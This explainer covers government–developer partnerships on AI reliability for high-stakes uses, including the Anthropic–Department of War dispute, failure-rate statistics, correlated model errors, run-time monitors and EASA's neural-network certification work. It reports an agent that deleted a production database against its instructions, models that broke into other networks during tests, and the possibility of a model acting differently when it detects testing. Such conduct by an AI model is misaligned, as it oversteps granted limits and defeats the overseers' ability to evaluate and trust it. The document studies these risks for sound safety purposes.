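# Reliability research partnerships between governments and AI developers for high-stakes systems

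## What is a reliability research partnership?

A reliability research partnership is an arrangement in which a public body and an AI developer share models, data, staff, facilities or money to measure or improve a system's reliability. The idea became widely known on 26 February 2026 through a dispute between Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human taking part in the decision. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on research to improve the systems' reliability, and that the Department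 had not accepted.

Anthropic also wanted its contract to rule out that use. The Department refused, and the lawsuits that followed have so far brought one ruling for each side, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The doubt behind the dispute extends beyond weapons to every high-stakes system, meaning any system whose failure can cause death, serious injury, or the loss of a critical service or a basic right. Examples include flight controls and software that decides who receives a disability benefit.

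### Reliability, capability, security and legitimacy

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it is required to do, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. For example, a model might help an air-defence operator by labelling each aircraft on the radar screen as friendly, hostile or civilian. A developer built the model, a defence contractor connected it to the radar, and an air force uses it. Its reliability is the chance that it correctly labels a given number of certain aircraft, at certain ranges and in certain weather. That chance falls as the number of aircraft rises. If the model errs on one aircraft in a thousand, and the errors are independent, the chance that it labels 1,000 aircraft without a mistake is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent.

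The US government has a similar official definition. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The definition includes no probability or number of uses, so an agency can adopt it without committing to a figure.

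Capability is what a system can do at its best, and it is easy to confuse with reliability because most published scores are average success rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an average can leave out. One of its twelve measures, outcome consistency, comes from running the same task many times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when the system always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Suppose two aircraft models each work through ten radar recordings, made at different ranges and in different weather, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. The first scores 1 because it is right on every run of eight recordings and wrong on every run of the other two. The second is right on 80 per cent of the runs of each recording, so it scores 0.36. An air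 force can use the first model because the operator knows the range and the weather and can ignore the screen when they are bad, but the operator of the second cannot tell when to ignore it.

Rabanser and colleagues based their framework on aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, where they found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is steady performance when inputs or surroundings change slightly. Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in their narrow sense, is a limit on how bad the failures are. They deliberately left safety out of their overall score because a system that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent would still have a high average. A later survey, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), adds two properties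 for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory: whether people can recover from a failure and whether they can govern the system at all.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They studied software agents, which carry out tasks with digital tools, and newer models have appeared since. The result undercuts the assumption that the next, more capable model will automatically be more reliable, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a targeting system would err.

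Security is a model's resistance to attack, such as an enemy's false radar signals. It doesn't cover failures that happen without an attacker, such as mistaking a flock of birds for a drone. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, which is reasonable for office software, but weapons engineers have to consider them. *Weapons Autonomy*, by the Federation of American Scientists, quoted a Department of Defense directive that lists jamming, false signals and decoys as causes of failure, along with unforeseen situations on the battlefield. The directive's drafters were worried about "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to hit. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is still meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failure. A reliability figure from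 a test without an enemy is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in war.

Legitimacy is the question of whether a use is acceptable even if the system works. Anthropic's second refusal was about legitimacy. Amodei objected to the mass surveillance of Americans because he thought it incompatible with democratic values. A better model would only make such surveillance more thorough, so reliability research could not meet that objection or settle who is entitled to make it. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, asked whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress should draw the line, and found no answer in the June directive. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, but he also wrote that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not exist yet, which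 a lower error rate would not supply.

### How engineers support a claim of reliability

A reliability figure holds only for its operating conditions, meaning the environments, inputs and tasks that the claim covers. If the testers of the aircraft model used recordings from a desert, they have learned little about how it will perform over a busy sea lane. The Department of War applied this principle to weapons that shoot down drones, in a release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Once the armed services have reviewed the safety of such a weapon for a particular set-up and use, they are not to review it again until a "material change" brings a new risk.

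With AI models, the difficulty is "material change". In the AI strategy it adopted on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) told officials to get suppliers' latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. A new version can fail on inputs that the old version handled well, so the old test results do not simply carry over, and a month is a short time to collect new ones.

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which is checking that it does what its users need in real conditions. The aircraft model might pass verification by correctly labeling all forty aircraft types in the specification, but fail validation because its labels reach the operator in a field exercise several seconds after he has had to decide. In the June directive, the White House gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National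 Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for both.

The results then go into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use in given conditions. The case starts with a claim, for instance that the aircraft model is acceptable as an adviser to a trained operator at a particular radar site. It divides this into smaller claims (the model recognises the aircraft that fly there, it flags uncertain identifications, the operator notices most of its errors) and supports each with test results. Critics can then challenge any step in the argument. If the air force later removes the operator, the claim about noticing errors no longer holds, so the whole argument fails even though the model is unchanged. Evidence that a system works well as an aid to a person therefore does not show that it would work well alone.

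An assurance case also becomes outdated as conditions change, so someone has to keep monitoring the system in service. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials in charge of ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, but these officials were the ones who would need to know whether monitoring was planned.

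### Joint research, testing and purchase

Officials and companies use the word "partnership" for at least three activities. In joint research, the public body and the developer work on a question that neither can answer yet, such as why the aircraft model fails in heavy rain, and the developer may rebuild the model based on what they find. In government testing, a public body examines a finished model and reports what it can do and where it fails. The best-known bodies that do this are CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. In a purchase, an agency obtains a product for its own use, and anything the two sides learn about reliability is a by-product.

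The labels on actual deals do little to distinguish these arrangements. In July 2025 the Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced "partnerships" with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, awarding each company an agreement with a ceiling of $200 million to build AI agents for military work. The agreements also involved more than a purchase. Anthropic said it would build prototypes, train them further on the Department's data, and exchange performance data and operational feedback. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit and found a provision in all four agreements for sharing information in both directions.

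That exchange is much of what a reliability research partnership needs, but it served a different purpose. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Many of the pages are heavily redacted, so they may include some work on reliability that we can't see. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June directive celebrates the agreements with eight AI companies that the Department announced in May 2026. Those agreements are closer to simple acquisition, because they were meant to put the companies' products on classified networks.

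The June directive covers reliability research and cooperation with developers separately. In one passage, the White House told agencies to prioritize research on reliability, robustness and control, but named no developer as a partner in it. In another, it told them to form security partnerships with willing companies: sharing threat intelligence, running joint exercises in which staff play the attacker, helping to vet personnel, and doing security research that companies cannot undertake alone. Four months after Anthropic's statement, the government had ordered both parts of what the company had offered, but had not combined them.

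### What each side brings

The case for joint research is that each side has things the other lacks. The developer has the model, including internal parameters that customers normally can't see, and engineers who can retrain it. It also has a long record of the model's failures, from its own tests and from other customers. An air force that rents the aircraft model can count its mistakes but would struggle to find out why it makes them.

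The state has the operational data. The Department of War counts its "combat-proven operational data from two decades" of operations among the United States' main advantages, and no developer could collect radar recordings of real intruders on its own. The state also has test ranges for weapons, and the June directive calls for a plan that includes one for AI, if Congress provides the money. It has classified knowledge of what an enemy's jammers and decoys can do. It also has the legal authority to permit a live-fire trial, clear a company's engineers to see secret data, and decide whether a system enters service.

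Expertise in risk is the most contested contribution. The released agreements required the companies to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", on the grounds that developers know best what their next models will be able to do. The AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, who called this a conflict of interest. She pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and argued that the public needs independent assessment. Her objection is strong against letting developers evaluate their own products, but weaker against asking them where those products tend to fail, provided someone else does the evaluation.

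The US military probably does not have enough of those other people. In 2023, the division that helps teach its staff the Department's guidelines on responsible AI had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026, it had filled three of those posts and was unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ's report on the audit.

### Legal forms

A joint project can take several legal forms, and each of them can also serve for something other than research.

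- A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation, usually without enforceable duties.
- A cooperative research and development agreement lets a US federal laboratory share staff, equipment and facilities with an outside partner, but not pay it.
- A grant pays for research that serves a public purpose, with no product for the government's own use in return.
- An other transaction agreement is a US government agreement, often for prototypes, that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. It is still legally binding, as Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* points out, and all four awards of July 2025 took this form, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*.
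- A procurement contract buys goods or services for the government's own use under the ordinary rules.

### Use restrictions and any-lawful-use clauses

The alternative to research is a use restriction, a contract term that forbids the customer to use a system for a named purpose, whether or not the law allows it. OpenAI announced a red line of this sort for its own deal with the Department, which Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The scope of this restriction is unclear because, according to both that article and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the term "autonomous weapon" has no agreed definition.

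Restrictions also differ in how long they are likely to last. If a developer forbids a use because its model makes too many mistakes, research may eventually remove the reason for the restriction, but better performance won't do so if the developer considers the use wrong in itself. Anthropic asked for one restriction mainly of the first type and one of the second in the same negotiation.

An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a system for every purpose the law permits. In its January strategy, the Department of War ordered its officials to put such language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The clause's defenders give a practical reason and a constitutional one. A senior official told the news site Axios that it was not practical to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon and Anthropic clash over AI weapons and surveillance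 safeguards* (2026). In a reply to Amodei quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War*, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the Department would always follow the law but would not "bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company".

Neither reason concerns whether the system works. A system can be unfit for a lawful use, but under an any-lawful-use clause the developer's doubts about its fitness have no contractual force. The legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that the clause shifts risk management to the government. That could be a sound arrangement, since the government commands the forces and answers for them, but the government would need the time and staff to test what it buys. In the same January strategy, the Department listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials were to eliminate "blockers".

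## How much evidence shows that a system is reliable enough?

The amount of testing a government needs depends on how rarely the system must fail. A few thousand trials can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 uses. Confirming the failure rates that people expect of airliners would take hundreds of thousands of years of flying, so nobody can establish them by testing alone.

Suppose an air force wants to show that its aircraft-labelling model mislabels fewer than one aircraft in 1,000. It tests the model on *n* aircraft and sees no errors. A model with a small error rate *p* would still produce that result with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the error rate at which this probability is only 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 with logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. According to this "rule of three",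 the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* independent trials with no failures is about 3/*n*.

The air force therefore needs about 3,000 trials without an error. One error raises the total needed to about 4,750, and two raise it to about 6,300. The air force should choose the number of trials before testing starts, because testers who add trials whenever the model makes an error give an unreliable model several chances to pass.

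The trials also have to be independent and of the right kind. Three thousand radar sweeps of one airliner are much closer to one trial than to 3,000. If the air force mainly fears that the model will label an airliner as hostile, it needs 3,000 separate encounters with airliners. A mixed test set with only 200 airliners would leave an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on the rate of that error, even if the model got every one right.

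### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The most quoted target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft just met this target, it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure to confirm the rate, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for the whole fleet.

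The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and they could infer little about the true rate from a single failure.

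Programmers usually test a program, fix the faults they find and test again. They can plot the falling failure rate and extend the curve to predict later failure rates. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. For one program, they predicted that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

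Littlewood and Strigini explained why testing and fixing a program brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so programmers remove them first, and each later fix improves the program less. In data from a military command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

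They also concluded that if someone with no prior opinion sees a program run for *t* hours without failing, they should put the chance that it will run for another *t* hours at one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, they should put the chance of a further million at about one in 1,000. Anyone who is confident of a million hours after such a test must therefore have been confident before it.

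That confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as the developer's record, which is also weak. Again assuming no prior opinion, a developer whose last ten products all met their targets has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding with the next one. A 1 in 12 chance of failure is far too high for an aircraft, and even that figure is optimistic because it assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long failure-free test helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

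Driverless cars gave the argument a much wider audience. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people than that. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about twelve and a half years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. A few million miles would be enough to test a claim about injuries, which are some 70 times as common as deaths.

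These results do not rule out measuring reliability, for three reasons. The first is that some useful targets are within reach. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), writing from the UK's defence laboratory, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warned that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Similarly, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

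Another reason is that some systems can be tested much faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli assumed a flight-control computer that takes in ten inputs a second and can't be tested faster than it runs in flight. When they assumed instead a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time fell from over a million years to 1.32 years. A model that answers occasional questions is closer to this second case, and its developer can run thousands of copies side by side. Testing is then limited by the supply of realistic inputs with known correct answers. An air force, for example, may have recordings of only a few hundred real intruders, and replaying them adds no new evidence.

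Finally, the reliability target depends on the alternative to using the system. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects a crew from the enemy also brings more faults. They added that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk if human surgeons often fail at the same task. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) applies this reasoning to early release. Imperfect cars might improve faster on the road and save more lives overall, but a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry. Officials who accept a lower target for such reasons can test whether a system meets it, but those who keep the aviation target need another kind of evidence.

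### How small errors add up over a long task

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and can fail at any of them. If an agent completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete about 60 per cent of 50-step tasks (0.99⁵⁰). To complete 99 per cent of them, it could fail on only about one step in 5,000. For continuous control, the same calculation gives an extremely strict requirement. Butler and Finelli's flight computer handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight, so a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight allows fewer than three failures per thousand trillion inputs.

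Testing the steps separately doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. If an agency wants fewer than one failure in 1,000 tasks of 50 steps, each step must fail less than once in 50,000 attempts. By the rule of three, the agency would need to run 150,000 steps without a failure, which is the number of steps in 3,000 tasks.

The 60 per cent figure is only a rough guide to real agents. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better, and so will one whose mistakes cluster in a few bad runs. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends that they examine everything the agent did as well as the result. An agent can complete its task and still do serious damage along the way. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

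### Why backup systems fail together

Engineers often build a reliable system out of less reliable parts by duplicating them. For example, a system might run three programs and take a majority vote on the answer, so that it fails only when at least two err at once. If each program errs once in a million runs and the errors are independent, each of the three pairs has a one in a trillion chance of erring together, so the system's chance of failing is about three in a trillion per run. Butler and Finelli calculated that such a system, running once a second, would have about one chance in 100 million of failing in an hour. Without assuming independence, they could say only that the chance was between zero and about one in 100.

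Knight and Leveson had tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using a task quite close to the air force's. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked independently, using the same specification, and produced 27 versions, each of which had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

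Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases. Judging from the test statistic Knight and Leveson reported, this would have happened about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults were mostly subtle mathematical errors. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others wrote checks for whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The students' backgrounds don't seem to explain the pattern, since the shared faults Knight and Leveson had analysed involved versions from both universities.

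Knight and Leveson noted that the programs were short, that most of the students had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, and that the result might not hold for other problems. They claimed only that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than the theory predicts. Littlewood and Strigini later gave a reason to expect the same result elsewhere. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, and another program is more likely to fail on it too. This can happen even if the two teams never share an idea.

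The question has become practical again because language models make it cheap to produce extra versions of a program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to generate many programs from one specification. A buyer might also try to use several AI models to check one another, but recent experiments suggest that the models share errors too.

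Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues estimated how many independent judges would provide the same information by dividing the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, here 0.56. By this measure, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote among the three was right 93.3 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 92 per cent average for a single model.

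Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that adding judges beyond five helped very little, and that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

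It is less clear whether buying from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the most capable models' errors were about as closely correlated across companies as within one. The errors of strong and weak models were much less alike, but a panel that mixed them was slightly less accurate on the same 400 pairs than the three strong models alone. An air force that buys a second leading model as a backup should therefore measure how often both models fail on the same aircraft, rather than estimate it by multiplying their error rates.

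### What makes a test result void

All of these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Strigini repeated this point in a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). He said the driverless-car calculation was correct and described its premise as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". That premise can fail in several ways for a military AI model.

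Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same computer operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. The air force therefore has no accepted way to convert the aircraft model's desert results into an error rate over the sea, and it has to collect new recordings.

Reliability is even harder to show when an enemy chooses the inputs, because the rule of three applies only to inputs drawn at random from normal use. Suppose a model errs on one input in a million. An enemy who finds one of those inputs can present it every time, and the error rate in battle will be close to 100 per cent even though the test result was accurate. Testers can employ their own attackers, but a failed attack shows only that those people did not find a weakness in the time they had.

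New versions also invalidate old results. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that a faulty repair could make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by it. A programmer who repairs ordinary software can at least identify the lines that changed, whereas retraining an AI model may change its behaviour on any input. Within the Department of War's 30-day limit for fielding a new model, a single copy could run for at most 720 hours. If it never failed in that time, the test would support a claim of no more than one failure in 240 hours.

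Finally, a model might behave differently when something in its inputs reveals that it is being tested. If the model can distinguish staged exercises from real operations, even a million error-free trials in staged exercises bound its error rate only in those exercises, not in war. Testers have to make the test indistinguishable from real use, or run the model silently alongside human operators in real operations and compare its answers with theirs.

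The answers in the test may also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues started with a set of 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks but kept only 26, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. To show an error rate below one in 1,000, an air force needs an answer key that is wrong less often than that, so somebody has to know what each radar echo in the test really was.

### What proof, monitors and human review add

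Mathematical proof is a possible alternative to trials because it covers every case at once. Engineers can prove, for instance, that a piece of software never issues a command unless two modules agree. Littlewood and Strigini saw two limits. A proof can contain mistakes, though better tools can reduce these. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They thought proof might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they could not name any such problem.

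The second limit is especially serious for AI models. To prove that the aircraft model never mislabels an airliner, someone would first have to define mathematically what every airliner looks like on radar. People use a trained model because they can't write that definition. Engineers can hope to prove narrower properties, such as that a small change in the radar signal won't change the label, but this wouldn't show that the label is correct. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has looked for mathematical guarantees of AI behaviour.

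A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks the system in service and intervenes when something looks wrong. Knight and Leveson described two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the movable surfaces on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turned red if the outputs of two programs differed. Both arrangements work because pilots can land safely without the system and trains can safely wait. An air-defence crew may have no safe fallback, since people could die if the monitor blocks a shot at a hostile aircraft because the model's confidence seems low.

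A monitor also helps only with the errors that it catches. Suppose the aircraft model errs once in 1,000 labels, and the monitor missed one error in 100 during testing. The rate of uncaught errors is one in 100,000 only if the monitor misses the same share of the model's errors in use. If the testers measured the monitor on ordinary errors, it may miss far more of the model's worst ones, since an input that causes an error in the model may cause one in the monitor too. The testers can be certain only that the rate of uncaught errors is no higher than the model's own error rate. A simple monitor, such as one that blocks any shot outside a marked area, is easier to test and less likely to share the model's faults, but it can't detect whether an aircraft inside the area is hostile.

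Human review is the most common safeguard. Rabanser and colleagues credit it for the success of AI coding assistants, which are often wrong but widely used because programmers check their work before it takes effect. They say an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

The reviewer needs time and a way of telling which answers to doubt. A programmer has hours, but the operator at the radar screen may have only seconds. He could concentrate on the doubtful labels if the model stated lower confidence when it was wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability to signal errors had not noticeably improved on one of their two benchmarks and had got worse in some of the newest models. The operator also gets less practice at catching errors as the model improves, since at an error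 rate of one in 1,000 almost every label he sees is correct. Human review also slows down testing, because the air force can run 10,000 copies of the model overnight but has to measure the reliability of the model and operator together with real crews working at normal speed.

### How reliable current models are

Rabanser and colleagues provide the broadest measurements so far. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted the 26 customer-service tasks five times, along with 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, also five times. Where they could, the researchers switched off the random sampling that normally varies a model's answers.

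The same model still often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next. Over the two years, reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. For many models, a small change in wording, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", could turn success into failure. Most models performed well, however, when the researchers deliberately made their tools fail.

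The newest models did get much better at estimating their overall success rate, and they broke the rules of a task less often. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common kind was wrong charges and refunds. A language model judged these violations, which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. They also tested each model with only one set of supporting software, and a different set might change the results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out more generally that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

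Even this work is far from supporting a claim about high-stakes use. Five attempts at each of 165 tasks make 825 runs. If a model had succeeded on every run and the runs had been independent, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on its failure rate at about one in 275. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, so the real bound would be weaker. To support a claim of one failure in 1,000, the researchers would have needed both a much larger set of tasks and a perfect model.

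No model was close to perfect. Error rates in the other 2026 experiments were also high: about one in ten for the best model on Colombian law, and 7 to 9 per cent for the three leading models as judges. None of these tasks resembles identifying aircraft, and a model built for one narrow purpose may do far better. But where errors are this common, a small test is enough to show that a system isn't good enough. A system that fails one time in ten has only about a 4 per cent chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure, and an agency can run those trials in an afternoon. The limits that Butler and Finelli described would start to matter only after a developer had made the system thousands of times more reliable.

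## How did aviation regulators and developers study neural networks together?

In 2019, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU, began research on neural networks with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up that builds software for autonomous flight. EASA wanted to learn how to write certification rules for them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later ran a similar project with the same company. The partners developed a method for building and checking a network that has one narrow task and doesn't change in service. EASA made its first proposal for rules more than six years after the first contract.

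### Why the usual software rules do not fit

Nobody can test flight software for the billions of hours that its reliability targets would require, so regulators examine how developers build it. The main standard, DO-178C, grades software by the worst effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). At level A, a developer must meet 71 objectives. Engineers start with requirements for the aircraft, derive requirements for each program, and trace each program requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must justify or remove any code that no requirement calls for.

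These checks reveal little about a neural network, because its behaviour depends mainly on numbers, called parameters, that a training program has adjusted to fit examples. A network usually has millions of parameters, and *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) pointed out that nobody can inspect or understand them one by one. An engineer can find the requirement behind the code that multiplies the parameters, and a single test image may run almost every line of that code. But no requirement explains why one of the parameters the network uses to recognise a runway is 0.31 rather than 0.29.

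### EASA's contracts with Daedalean

EASA and Daedalean worked under two Innovation Partnership Contracts, from July 2019 to March 2020 and from July 2020 to May 2021. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, such a contract lets the company draw on the regulator's technical expertise and safety culture, and lets the regulator see a new technology early enough to find the gaps in its rules. Each contract produced a report of about 135 pages, which the partners edited for publication.

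The second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), updates the 2021 text. Six of its authors worked for EASA and seven for Daedalean. Under its disclaimer, nothing in the report was binding advice or a reason to expect future certification, so EASA remained free to refuse approval later. Daedalean kept all the intellectual property. For confidentiality, the public version leaves out the fault tree, which shows how failures of individual parts could combine, and the section on fitting the network into the full system. An outside engineer can therefore study the method but can't check the whole safety argument for Daedalean's product.

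The first project studied a camera system that guides a pilot to a runway. The second studied a civilian system, similar to the air force's aircraft-labelling model, that warns of nearby aircraft. In this second system, a 12-megapixel camera on the nose photographs the sky, and ordinary software cuts each picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The network draws a box around any aircraft in a tile and gives it a label, such as fixed-wing aircraft, helicopter or drone, with a confidence score. Ordinary software then links the boxes from successive pictures into a track. Cima and colleagues kept machine learning out of this step because that made the safety analysis easier.

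The tracking step keeps a small error rate from causing frequent false alarms. At one picture a second, the network processes about 54 tiles a second, or 194,000 an hour. If it reported a non-existent aircraft in one tile in 10,000, the pilot would get about 19 false alarms an hour. The tracker therefore shows an aircraft only after it has confirmed the first detection. This removes brief errors but not those the network repeats in every picture, such as the traffic cones that Cima and colleagues say it consistently detected as helicopters.

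The partners limited the system's intended use to flight in clear weather, at least 300 feet above the ground, between an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset. It would supplement an aircraft's existing collision-avoidance equipment.

Cima and colleagues then rated the effects of each failure, first with the system advising a pilot and then with it sending its output to an aircraft that flies itself. If the advisory system stops working and warns the crew, the failure is minor. If it stops without warning them while another aircraft is a threat, the failure is hazardous, the second most serious class. In the self-flying aircraft, the same failure is catastrophic. For large aircraft, regulators generally allow about one hazardous failure in ten million flight hours and one catastrophic failure in a billion. Removing the pilot can therefore make the target 100 times stricter for the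 same network.

The milder ratings for the adviser assume that pilots will watch for traffic as carefully as they did before they had the system. Cima and colleagues stated this assumption but left human factors out of the report. The assumption is weak because people tend to relax when a machine is usually right.

### The W-shaped process

Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the right side, checking each level against its requirements. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for training the neural network, which turned the drawing into a W.

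1. Engineers write the requirements for the network, including its operating conditions and how accurate it must be.
2. They collect and label separate sets of data for training, validation and testing.
3. Before training starts, they choose the measures of error, the candidate designs, the method of selecting among them, and the hardware and software for training.
4. They train the candidates, compare them on the validation data and keep the best one.
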